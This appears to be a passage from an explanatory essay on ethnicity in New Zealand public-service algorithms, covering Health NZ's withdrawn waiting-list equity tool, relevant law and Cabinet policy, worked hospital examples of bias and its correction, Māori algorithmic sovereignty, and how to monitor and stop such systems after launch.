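The panel concluded that such a tool is legally and ethically justifiable where inequities are demonstrable, but that neither team had followed best practice in building one. It recommended keeping the tools for now, provided statisticians recalculate the weights. They would take everyone on a waiting list on a given day, follow them for a year or more, and estimate how much ethnicity, deprivation and rurality each delay surgery when the other factors are equal.

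Health New Zealand accepted all the recommendations except the one to keep the tools, because it wanted "a fundamental relook" rather than an improved version. The Southern district had stopped using its tool in November 2023, and Northland had also stopped. Auckland was to return to its earlier system. RNZ's *Health NZ drops tool that factored in ethnicity for waitlists* (2024) reported the decision on 1 August 2024. RNZ's *Health NZ drops equity adjustor tool* (2024) reported that Reti, by then health minister, supported it.

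The decision to withdraw the tool was defensible, since nobody could show that it worked. But nobody had tested the earlier system to the same standard either, and the panel saw clear evidence that Māori, Pacific, rural and poorer patients waited longer under ordinary booking. If an agency withdraws a tool for lack of evidence, it should measure the waits under whatever replaces it.

### What the law allows

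The Human Rights Act 1993 prohibits discrimination on grounds that include race and ethnic origin. Discrimination is direct when an organisation treats people differently because of their ethnicity. It is indirect when a rule that applies to everyone disadvantages one ethnic group and the organisation can't justify the rule. A score that adds points for being Māori explicitly treats people differently by ethnicity. If those points are removed, the score could still be indirect discrimination if it regularly underestimates the needs of Māori.

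The Act also allows measures to achieve equality. As Health New Zealand explains in its evaluation, measures taken in good faith to help people disadvantaged by discrimination don't count as discrimination under this Act or the New Zealand Bill of Rights Act 1990. But they must be rational and proportionate to the disadvantage. If Māori patients wait ten days longer than others with the same clinical priority, a head start of about ten days is easy to defend, but one of 60 days is not. The Auckland hospitals would have struggled to show that their weights were proportionate, because they had never estimated the delay the weights were supposed to offset. So the panel's finding that such a tool can be lawful doesn't establish that this one was.

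### The 2024 Cabinet directive

Six weeks after Health New Zealand dropped the tool, the government gave its agencies general instructions on how to treat ethnicity. The Cabinet Office's *Needs-based Service Provision* (2024) implements a promise in the governing parties' coalition agreements to base public services on "need, not race". It expresses concern that agencies may use ethnic identity as a proxy for need, and so treat it as a sufficient reason to target a service.

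The directive doesn't ban ethnicity. It says "all variables should be considered before ethnic identity is automatically used" to determine need. An agency may still propose a service for one group if it meets these conditions:

- It shows with evidence that the group has worse outcomes than the general population and that general services can't fix this.
- It assesses what other New Zealanders would go without as a result.
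- It regularly reviews whether the service is still necessary.

A service designed around one culture should normally be open to everyone, unless there is a strong reason to restrict it, such as value for money.

Government departments must follow the directive. Crown entities such as Health New Zealand should follow it as far as possible, taking their legal duties into account. The Pae Ora (Healthy Futures) Act 2022 gave Health New Zealand such a duty, since one of the Act's purposes at the time of the review was to achieve equity in health outcomes, "in particular for Māori".

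The directive doesn't mention algorithms. A waiting list score is open to everyone, so it isn't a targeted service in the ordinary sense, but the directive's sentence about determining need clearly applies to it. The Equity Adjustor Score would probably have failed because it lacked the required analysis, but a score with weights calculated from local waiting times might have passed.

The directive still appears to be in force after the 2026 general election, with no sign that Cabinet has withdrawn it. It came out of the previous coalition agreements, so new ones could easily change it. The final count left the governing coalition short of a majority, as Reuters' *New Zealand’s ruling coalition falls short of majority in election final count* (2026) reported on 27 November. The same day, the caretaker prime minister, Christopher Luxon, said formal talks with the centrist Opportunity Party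 would begin, according to Xinhua's *New Zealand PM says coalition negotiations could take time after election deadlock* (2026).

### One underestimate, three ways to correct it

The hypothetical hospital can show what is at stake for patients. As before, 240 of its 2,000 Māori patients and 640 of its 8,000 other patients need home visits. Its nurses can now visit 1,200 people. A new model sorts patients by the illness on their records and ignores ethnicity:

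| Recorded illness | Māori who need a visit | Others who need a visit | Model's estimate for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 80 of 200 (40%) | 240 of 600 (40%) | 40% |
| Moderate | 100 of 400 (25%) | 180 of 1,200 (15%) | 17.5% |
| Little or none | 60 of 1,400 (4%) | 220 of 6,200 (4%) | 4% |

The model underestimates the risk for Māori patients with moderate illness because they are more likely to have undiagnosed heart failure. In that band, 200 of the 400 Māori patients have it, compared with 200 of the 1,200 others. Whatever their ethnicity, 40% of the patients in the band with heart failure need a visit, compared with 10% of those without it.

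The 800 patients with severe illness get visits first, which leaves 400 visits for the 1,600 with moderate illness. Scores within the band differ slightly, for reasons unrelated to need, so without ethnicity about 100 of those visits go to Māori patients and 300 to others. The hospital has three ways to change this:

- **Add ethnicity to the model.** Its estimate becomes 25% for Māori patients in the band and 15% for the others, so all 400 visits go to Māori.
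- **Set separate cut-offs.** The hospital keeps the scores but lowers the cut-off for Māori and raises it for others until each group gets 200 of the visits.
- **Measure need better.** A blood test finds the 400 patients with heart failure, and they get the visits.

| | Visits to Māori | Visits to others | Māori in need who get a visit | Others in need who get a visit | Total in need who get a visit |
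|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 300 | 900 | 105 | 285 | 390 |
| Add ethnicity | 600 | 600 | 180 | 240 | 420 |
| Separate cut-offs | 400 | 800 | 130 | 270 | 400 |
| Blood test | 400 | 800 | 160 | 320 | 480 |

Adding ethnicity to the model reaches 75 more Māori patients who need a visit, but 45 fewer other patients who need one. Adding the blood test reaches the most patients in need overall. It gives each group the same number of visits as the separate cut-offs do, but 80 more of those visits go to people who need them. Once the hospital has the test results, adding ethnicity does not improve the model.

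An assessor who compared only true positive rates, a common check, would have seen no problem with the original model, because it identified 44% of the Māori patients who needed a visit and 45% of the other patients who needed one. The fault appears when Māori and other patients with the same score are compared on their need for a visit.

Patients also have to be able to get the blood test. If half of the Māori patients with heart failure missed it because of the fee or the distance, and the spare visits went to patients without the condition, the hospital would still help about 450 people in need. But only 120 to 130 of them would be Māori, compared with 180 if the hospital had added ethnicity as an input instead.

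### The argument for including ethnicity

Supporters can build their case on four premises:

1. A service should go first to the people who need it most.
2. Among people who look alike on every other recorded factor, Māori have greater need on average.
3. A score that leaves out ethnicity will therefore rank some Māori below people with less need.
4. The agency already holds the information that would correct the error, and it has a duty to reduce inequity.

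Few people dispute the first premise, so the argument depends mostly on the second. The odds ratio of 1.46 for deaths from treatable conditions is good evidence for the second premise in health care generally. In the Royal Australasian College of Surgeons' *Equity adjustor tool a step in the right direction*, Northland surgeon Maxine Ronald points out that Māori women have the same survival from breast cancer in rich and poor areas, whereas survival among other women varies with the deprivation of their area. She concludes that wealth does not protect Māori. Data on individual incomes would make this more convincing, since a poor family can live in a rich suburb. *Disparities in time to breast cancer surgery in New Zealand*, which is more relevant to waiting lists, found that ethnicity influenced how much delays varied with deprivation. It supports using both ethnicity and deprivation in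 a tool like Auckland's.

However, general evidence of need isn't enough to set the weights for a particular waiting list. Before the Equity Adjustor Score was applied, a specialist had already examined each patient and judged how urgent the operation was. The second premise therefore has to hold among patients with the same clinical priority, and nobody had tested that. Correcting unfair delay is a separate reason for adding points, and it requires evidence of how much longer Māori wait.

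Anyone who justifies using ethnicity because it improves prediction would also have to accept some unwelcome results. Asian New Zealanders die of treatable conditions less often than Europeans, so a purely predictive score would move them down the list. The Auckland formula put them in the same category as Europeans, which makes sense as a measure to help disadvantaged groups but not as a forecast. Improving prediction could also justify putting ethnicity back into RoC\*RoI, the prison risk score from which Corrections removed it, and so raising the scores of Māori prisoners. Supporters can soundly reply that the exception for equality measures covers help and not penalties, and that unequal prosecution distorts the records behind a prison score.

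The Treaty provides an argument for using ethnicity that does not depend on prediction. Vykopal's working group gave Māori patients a larger adjustment than Pacific patients because of the hospitals' Treaty obligations. Someone could accept this argument and doubt the statistical one, or the reverse. An agency that relies on both should state how many points of the adjustment each accounts for, so that people can see what they disagree about.

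### The argument against

Opponents can also start from need:

1. Need belongs to individuals, so an agency should measure it directly.
2. Ethnicity is a poor guide to the need of any one person.
3. Treating people differently because of their ethnicity requires a strong justification, even if it makes a score more accurate on average.
4. Other measures can do the same job.

The example supports the second premise. When the hospital added ethnicity, 200 Māori patients without heart failure got visits while 200 other patients with heart failure did not. Errors in the records make this worse. The Auckland tool treated anyone with no recorded ethnicity as neither Māori nor Pacific. If its files were no better than the national health index, about a fifth of Māori patients would not have received the points for ethnicity.

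But leaving ethnicity out also misjudges individuals. In the unchanged model, 150 Māori patients with heart failure didn't get a visit, while 250 other patients who didn't have heart failure did. Area deprivation scores also misjudge individuals, so opponents need the third premise to explain why using ethnicity is worse than using an address. They can point out that the law singles out ethnicity for good historical reasons, and that patients may lose trust in a list if they think it ranks them by race. These are reasons to demand strong evidence and to limit the weight given to ethnicity. They don't justify a ban, and neither the law nor the Cabinet directive imposes one.

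In some services, but not all, other measures can take the place of ethnicity as an input. *Cxbladder Triage in Haematuria Assessment Reduces Time From Referral to Specialist Assessment* reports that a test for patients with blood in their urine shortened the time to specialist assessment and bladder cancer treatment, and improved equity for Māori. The Māori patients were on average ten years younger than the Europeans when their doctors referred them. A rule that relied heavily on age would have placed many of them lower on the list, which a test for the disease itself avoids.

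Direct measures can fail too. The scores that surgeons use to set clinical priority are partly subjective, and the review panel cites research in which some surgeons first decided whether to operate and then chose a score to match. In a 2006 study of heart bypass patients, Māori and Pacific patients had slightly higher scores, but this made no difference to their final priority. The revised general practice formula, which also leaves out ethnicity, is another likely example.

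The two sides disagree most about what to do until a better measure exists. For an offer of extra help, it seems reasonable to use ethnicity in the meantime, with a weight calculated from local data and a date for reviewing it. Using ethnicity to rank a surgical waiting list requires stronger evidence, because every patient who moves up pushes someone else back. In either case, the agency should work on the better measure, and check that it reaches Māori, before the review date.

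### One starting age for bowel screening

A rule can treat everyone the same and still benefit one group much less. New Zealand's bowel screening programme used to invite people from the age of 60, but 58% of bowel cancers in Māori women occurred before that age, compared with 27% in non-Māori women. In 2025 the government decided to lower the starting age to 58 for everyone. This will help both groups, but two years can close only a small part of the gap.

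Inviting Māori earlier would be a separate cut-off, like the one for heart checks. The 58% is weaker evidence for inviting them earlier than it looks, because the Māori population is young. Suppose that among both Māori and other women, 10 in every 100,000 under 60 develop bowel cancer each year, and 150 in every 100,000 aged 60 or over. If 88% of Māori women and 75% of other women are under 60, then 33% of the Māori cases and 17% of the others will occur before 60, even though the risk at a given age is the same.

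Officials therefore need the rate of bowel cancer at each age for Māori and for other people. If Māori women at 52 have the same risk as other women at 58, a rule based on equal risk would invite them six years earlier. If the two groups have the same risk at each age, an earlier invitation would need a different justification, such as later diagnosis or poorer survival among Māori. Officials should also count the harm from extra colonoscopies, which occasionally injure healthy people and take up appointments that patients with symptoms are waiting for.

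## Who judges the result, and how it is monitored

Even if officials knew the bowel cancer rate at every age and how often colonoscopies cause injuries, they would still have to decide how many injuries an earlier diagnosis is worth. Assessing an algorithm requires the same kind of decision. Suppose the hospital's model misses 25% of the Māori patients who need a home visit and 15% of the other patients who need one. A manager might accept the gap because the nurses missed far more people in both groups. A Māori family might object that the hospital shouldn't launch a system it knows works worse for them. More data would make the estimate of the gap more precise, but couldn't settle whether the gap is acceptable.

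Someone also has to decide which kind of error is worse and whether the system should exist at all. Testing a prison risk score for accuracy doesn't establish whether Corrections should be scoring prisoners. The people who make these decisions largely determine the result of the assessment, so it matters whether Māori are among them. The Waitangi Tribunal has treated consulting Māori as a duty in its own right.

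### Māori algorithmic sovereignty

Māori data sovereignty is the idea that Māori data should be subject to Māori laws and governance. Brown and colleagues define Māori data to include information about Māori people, language and culture, and about environments in which Māori have rights or interests. The hospital's records of its Māori patients are therefore Māori data, regardless of who owns the computers that store them.

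Te Mana Raraunga, a network of Māori data experts, had already set out six principles for such data. In 2023 Brown and colleagues extended them to algorithms and called the result Māori algorithmic sovereignty. They added a right to challenge an algorithm's output, and privacy for groups as well as individuals. The last column below applies each principle to the hospital:

| Principle | What it covers | What changes in the hospital's test plan |
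|---|---|---|
| Rangatiratanga (authority) | Māori control over an algorithm's purpose, design and use | Māori representatives agree on the tolerable gap before anyone sees results, and can delay the launch |
| Whakapapa (relationships) | Openness about the people, data and motives involved | The plan lists the source of every dataset and any earlier use of the model on Indigenous people |
| Whanaungatanga (obligations) | Accountability, redress, and balancing individual and group rights | Testers lodge trial appeals and time how long a correction takes |
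| Kotahitanga (collective benefit) | Benefits for Māori individuals and communities, and training | The main result is the number of serious returns among Māori, and the hospital pays Māori analysts to work on the test |
| Manaakitanga (reciprocity) | Dignity, privacy and prior consent | The hospital seeks community consent before using the records, and withholds figures that could identify someone |
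| Kaitiakitanga (guardianship) | Protection of data and outputs according to tikanga | Scores get the same protection as medical records, and the supplier can't reuse them |

Brown and colleagues also propose a way to investigate a system that produces biased results for Māori:

1. Divide the system into its parts, such as motives, inputs, outputs and the decisions people make with them, and measure the bias.
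2. Use the principles to write questions about each part, and find out where the bias enters.
3. Fix the system, measure again, and compare the bias before and after.

The hospital could apply this to the model that did not account for undiagnosed heart failure. Asking about motives might reveal that managers mainly wanted to free up beds, and asking about inputs would lead the analysts to the missing diagnoses. After adding the blood test, they would measure the bias again to check that it had gone.

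The order of the steps is a weakness. A biased label may hide the problem from the first measurement, and then nobody will go on to ask about motives or inputs. The hospital should therefore ask about both before it builds anything, as Brown and colleagues would also prefer. They chose flexible questions because a more fixed set had worked well for some algorithms but was much harder to apply to others. However, two assessors may ask different questions about the same system, so a short compulsory list would make their findings easier to compare. The 2023 paper gives sample questions but no results from a real system, and Brown and colleagues accept that the principles may not increase Māori participation.

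### What Māori with asthma told researchers

People can raise problems in interviews that error rates don't show. Jayamini and colleagues studied 20 people with asthma, 17 women and three men, aged 18 to 76 and from both main islands. A Māori researcher on the team found participants through personal networks, social media and word of mouth, and interviewed each for 30 to 60 minutes, in person or by video. The group is too small and too informally chosen to show what share of Māori hold any given opinion.

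A 23-year-old woman asked how a prediction system would help someone having an asthma attack "in the middle of nowhere". She was asking what happens after a correct warning, which an accuracy test doesn't measure. A 37-year-old woman said she would be dead if she had relied on technology, because everyone's body is different. Others wanted plain words, something their grandparents could use, or the option of te reo Māori. Interviewees mentioned triggers such as cold weather, dust, exercise and other illnesses, and hardly any named one specific to Māori, so designers have little reason from these interviews to build a separate list of triggers for Māori.

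The study's numerical summary is less useful. Jayamini and colleagues used a language model trained on product reviews to classify the participants' answers, which produced nine neutral ratings and six positive ones. The question was about using technology to manage asthma, so someone who liked the idea of a smart inhaler could be counted as positive about AI. When the study came out, the researchers planned to take the findings back to the participants but had not yet done so. Under the principle of accountability, a hospital would schedule and budget for that step.

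### Objections to Māori control

The interviews show that Māori patients don't share one opinion, and no single body speaks for them all. A city hospital may treat people from dozens of iwi, and people who don't know their iwi. Brown and colleagues want consent from any Māori community an algorithm is applied to. If every community had a veto over a national heart-check model, one community's refusal could deny a useful check to patients elsewhere.

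The hospital can reduce this problem by separating the decisions. Iwi could agree with the hospital on how it uses their people's data, a panel that includes Māori patients could decide how large a gap is tolerable, and each patient could still refuse a visit. The hospital should publish who sits on the panel, who chose them and where they disagreed. Māori can still be represented when they disagree, as divided populations are by elected governments, but their representatives should be chosen carefully.

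Some people object to giving one group authority over a service that everyone uses. If a Māori panel stopped the model, the decision would affect 8,000 other patients who had no say in it. Supporters can cite Article 2 of the Treaty and the poor record of decisions made without Māori. Those are good arguments for Māori control over Māori data, but weaker ones for control over other people's care. A joint panel would answer much of the objection, but it won't satisfy people who believe the Treaty gives Māori the final decision, or those who want no separate Māori role.

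Finding time to judge the results is a practical problem because few people have the expertise. In a survey by the Government Chief Digital Officer, the official who leads the public service's use of AI, 70 public organisations reported 272 uses of AI. A panel that spent two days on each would need more than two working years. Many uses, such as summarising meetings, don't need that much attention. If one in ten could seriously harm someone, reviewing only those would take the panel about 11 weeks.

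Control over data can also conflict with open data, since outsiders need some of the information behind a result to check it. Kirikowhai Mikaere of Te Kāhui Raraunga, which works on data for a group of iwi leaders, rejects the idea that Māori want to lock data away. RNZ's *Iwi leaders unveil AI safeguards to protect Māori data* (2025) quotes Mikaere describing Māori data sovereignty as "not about restriction, but it's about distinction". The hospital can avoid much of the conflict by publishing its methods and error rates while keeping patients' records closed, which privacy law would normally require anyway. The conflict is harder to resolve if the panel wants to withhold an unflattering result because newspapers may use it to stereotype Māori. A public hospital can't promise secrecy, because anyone in New Zealand can request official information and the law allows only certain reasons for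 refusing. But it can agree to publish the panel's explanation next to the result.

### What the law requires

New Zealand has no general AI law. Bocacao, Knott and Lensen, in *Re-Engineering New Zealand Government Guidance for Trustworthy AI System Delivery*, describe a mixture of older laws, which bind agencies, and newer guidance, which mostly doesn't:

| Rule | Applies to | Binding? | Effect on an algorithm |
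|---|---|---|---|
| Official Information Act 1982 | Government agencies | Yes | People can find out the rules and reasons behind a decision about them |
| Human Rights Act 1993 | Agencies and companies | Yes | Prohibits unjustified discrimination |
| Privacy Act 2020 | Agencies and companies | Yes | Organisations must check that personal information is accurate before using it |
| Biometric Processing Privacy Code 2025 | Agencies and companies using, for example, face recognition | Yes | Organisations must weigh the benefits against the privacy risks |
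| Algorithm Charter 2020 | Agencies that sign it | No | Signatories promise to manage bias and allow appeals |
| Public Service AI Framework | Public service | No | Encourages fairness, openness and human oversight |
| National AI strategy 2025 | The whole country | No | Promotes the use of AI |

The Official Information Act requires an agency to explain how the facts led to its decision. Bocacao and colleagues argue that an approximate explanation produced afterwards isn't enough. If they are right, an agency can't let a model decide someone's case unless the agency can explain what the model did. The Privacy Act covers predictions as well as the records behind them, so a patient can ask to see a risk score and to have it corrected.

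The biometrics code is the most important of these rules for the supermarkets. It took effect for new systems in November 2025 and for existing ones in August 2026. The Privacy Commissioner issued it under the Privacy Act, so it has legal force. Before using face recognition, a store must consider the technology's cultural effects on Māori as well as general privacy risks.

These laws can help a Māori patient find out why the hospital didn't offer a visit, but none explicitly requires the hospital to measure whether its model misses Māori patients more often than others. Discrimination complaints usually start with someone who suspects unfair treatment, and a patient can't detect a ten-point gap from their own case.

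The Treaty may add a binding duty for government agencies. In the Human Rights Commission's *AI and Digital Technologies* (2026), Dayle Takitimu cites the High Court's ruling in Te Pou Matakana v Attorney-General, a dispute over vaccination data. Takitimu reads the ruling to mean that officials who use a legal power that affects Māori interests must follow the Treaty even if the law doesn't mention it, and concludes that the government must involve Māori in decisions about AI. The case wasn't about an algorithm, so it is uncertain how far a court would extend the ruling.

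### What agencies have only promised

The Charter makes the most detailed promises. Signatories agree to explain how algorithms inform decisions, have the algorithms peer reviewed regularly, and "embed" a Māori perspective in their development, according to data.govt.nz's *Algorithm charter*. Each agency rates the risk of its own algorithms and concentrates on those it rates as high risk. The Charter states that it can't fully address Māori data sovereignty. Brown and colleagues object that it promises a Māori perspective without giving Māori a right to take part, so an agency could keep the promise by asking its own staff what Māori might think.

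The Charter's 29 signatories include Corrections, the police and the Ministry of Health, but not Health New Zealand or NZQA. In December 2023 Stats NZ added a toolkit with a test for deciding which algorithms need a full impact assessment and a guide to carrying one out.

The later policies are no stricter. The Government Chief Digital Officer's *Public Service AI Framework* includes reducing inequalities among its aims, but states that it is "not binding". It also says that Cabinet prefers existing laws to a new AI Act and would regulate further only to "unlock innovation or address acute risks". An international database entry, *Algorithm Charter for Aotearoa New Zealand*, says the July 2025 national strategy focuses on using existing AI to raise productivity. That goal is reasonable, but it gives an assessor no standard for judging a gap between Māori and others.

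In August 2026 the Human Rights Commission called for a national approach to assessing the risks of AI, developed in partnership with Māori and covering companies as well as agencies. It also wants a public register of government algorithms, a system for reporting harm, and complaints procedures for groups as well as individuals. A group complaint could address the ten-point gap, which no single patient can see. The government doesn't have to accept these recommendations.

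### Do agencies keep their promises?

The consulting firm Taylor Fry reviewed the Charter's first year in *Lessons learned one year on* and found almost universal support among the agencies. There is much less evidence that they carried out their promises. Bocacao and colleagues report in *The Algorithm Charter has yet to develop into the world-class framework* that no agency had published an algorithm impact assessment in the toolkit's first two years. When they searched the signatories' websites in December 2025, they found only one list covering a whole agency's algorithms, from the Ministry of Justice.

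A website search can miss documents, and agencies have released some assessments when people asked for them. Other agencies may have done assessments without publishing them. But no independent body appears to be checking, so the public can't tell which agencies tested their models for bias. data.govt.nz's *Charter implementation plan* lists audits, an oversight body and a register only as steps that "may" follow. The government has since promised a register by 2027. Canada already requires its federal agencies to publish their assessments of automated decision systems.

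Signing the Charter is also a poor guide to what an agency discloses. NZQA hasn't signed, but outside reviewers have published results for Māori students from the marking model it uses. The police, who have signed, let their youth screening tool go for years without an accuracy check.

### How equal error rates can widen a gap

Even a published, favourable assessment describes the model only as it was when it was tested. The woman who asked about an attack in the middle of nowhere identified one way an accurate system can still fail.

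Suppose that before the model, the hospital's nurses arranged home visits at the bedside and reached 40% of the patients in need, among both Māori and other patients. In each group, the new model flags 75% of the patients in need and 10% of the rest, so its error rates are equal. But the hospital now arranges visits by telephone on weekday mornings, after patients have gone home. Māori patients are more often at work or live too far away, so 60% of flagged Māori patients get their visit, compared with 90% of other flagged patients. Every patient in need who gets no visit has a serious readmission, as do half of those who get one.

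| | Māori | Others | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All patients | 2,000 | 8,000 | – |
| Patients in need | 240 | 640 | – |
| Got a visit, before the model | 96 | 256 | – |
| Serious returns, before the model | 192 (9.6%) | 512 (6.4%) | 3.2 points |
| In need and flagged by the model | 180 (75%) | 480 (75%) | 0 points |
| Got a visit, with the model | 108 | 432 | – |
| Serious returns, with the model | 186 (9.3%) | 424 (5.3%) | 4.0 points |

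Both groups are better off, but Māori patients gain very little. The gap in serious returns grows from 3.2 to 4.0 points, and the ratio from 1.5 to 1.75. If the hospital phoned in the evenings and paid nurses to travel further, so that 90% of flagged Māori patients got a visit, returns among Māori patients would fall to 159 and the gap would shrink to 2.7 points without any change to the model.

### What to track after launch

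The hospital needs the baseline gap of 3.2 points from before the launch, because it can't reconstruct how the nurses would have chosen patients once they stop doing so. After the launch, it should compare the new gap with that baseline. One year's results aren't enough for this comparison, because chance could move the measured change in the gap by about two points in either direction, and the true increase of 0.8 points could easily go unnoticed.

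The hospital could detect a problem much earlier by tracking completed visits. In the first three months, the model would flag about 89 Māori patients and 304 others. The 30-point difference in completed visits would have a margin of error of about 11 points, so the hospital could detect it in that time.

Error rates become harder to measure once the system starts to work, because when a visit prevents a return, the flag looks like a mistake in the records. Of the 180 Māori patients the model correctly flagged, 54 avoid a return because of their visit, so only 126 still look like correct flags. With the 60 patients the model missed, that gives an apparent true positive rate of 68% (126 of 186). The same calculation for other patients gives 62% (264 of 424). An analyst who repeated the original test would conclude that the model now favours Māori, even though fewer of them are getting help.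 To avoid this, clinicians should judge need from notes written up to discharge, using a random sample of patients that includes those the model didn't flag.

Overrides need the same breakdown by ethnicity. If nurses cancel 20% of the flags for Māori patients and 10% of those for others, they may be correcting the model's mistakes or dismissing patients who need help. A clinician can find out which by reviewing a sample of the cancelled flags. The hospital should also record who changed the cut-off, the software or the way staff arrange visits, and when, since any of these changes could explain a sudden shift in the figures.

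Alistair Knott, one of the three authors who examined the Charter, has called for a regularly updated register of government algorithms that would include each one's performance and effect on equity, according to Scoop's *We Should Register And Robustly Evaluate AI Used Across Government Agencies*. Regular updates would make it harder for an agency to stop measuring after a good first result.

### When to stop the system

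Managers who have paid for a system will find reasons to keep it, so the hospital and its panel should agree before the launch on what would make them act. Their list might look like this:

| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| In any quarter, completed visits are over 10 points lower for flagged Māori than for others | Change how staff arrange visits within a month |
| Clinicians' reviews show that the model misses over 10 points more of the Māori patients in need | Have nurses check every unflagged Māori patient until the developers fix the model |
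| Over a year, the gap in serious returns is more than 2 points above the baseline | Stop using the model unless the panel agrees to continue |
| More than 5% of patients have no recorded ethnicity | Ask patients again before publishing any comparison |
| A patient dies after staff relied on a wrong score | Review the case at once, with power to stop the model that day |

A different panel could reasonably choose other numbers. The agreement should name the person who can switch the system off, and staff should practise working without it.

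Stopping an algorithm can also do harm. If the hospital in the example resumed its old method, the gap would go back to 3.2 points, but patients would have 94 more serious returns a year, six of them among Māori. The hospital should fix the telephone calls first and keep the model running. But if Corrections found that its risk score had become much less accurate for Māori, it should stop using the score in parole decisions while it looked for the cause.
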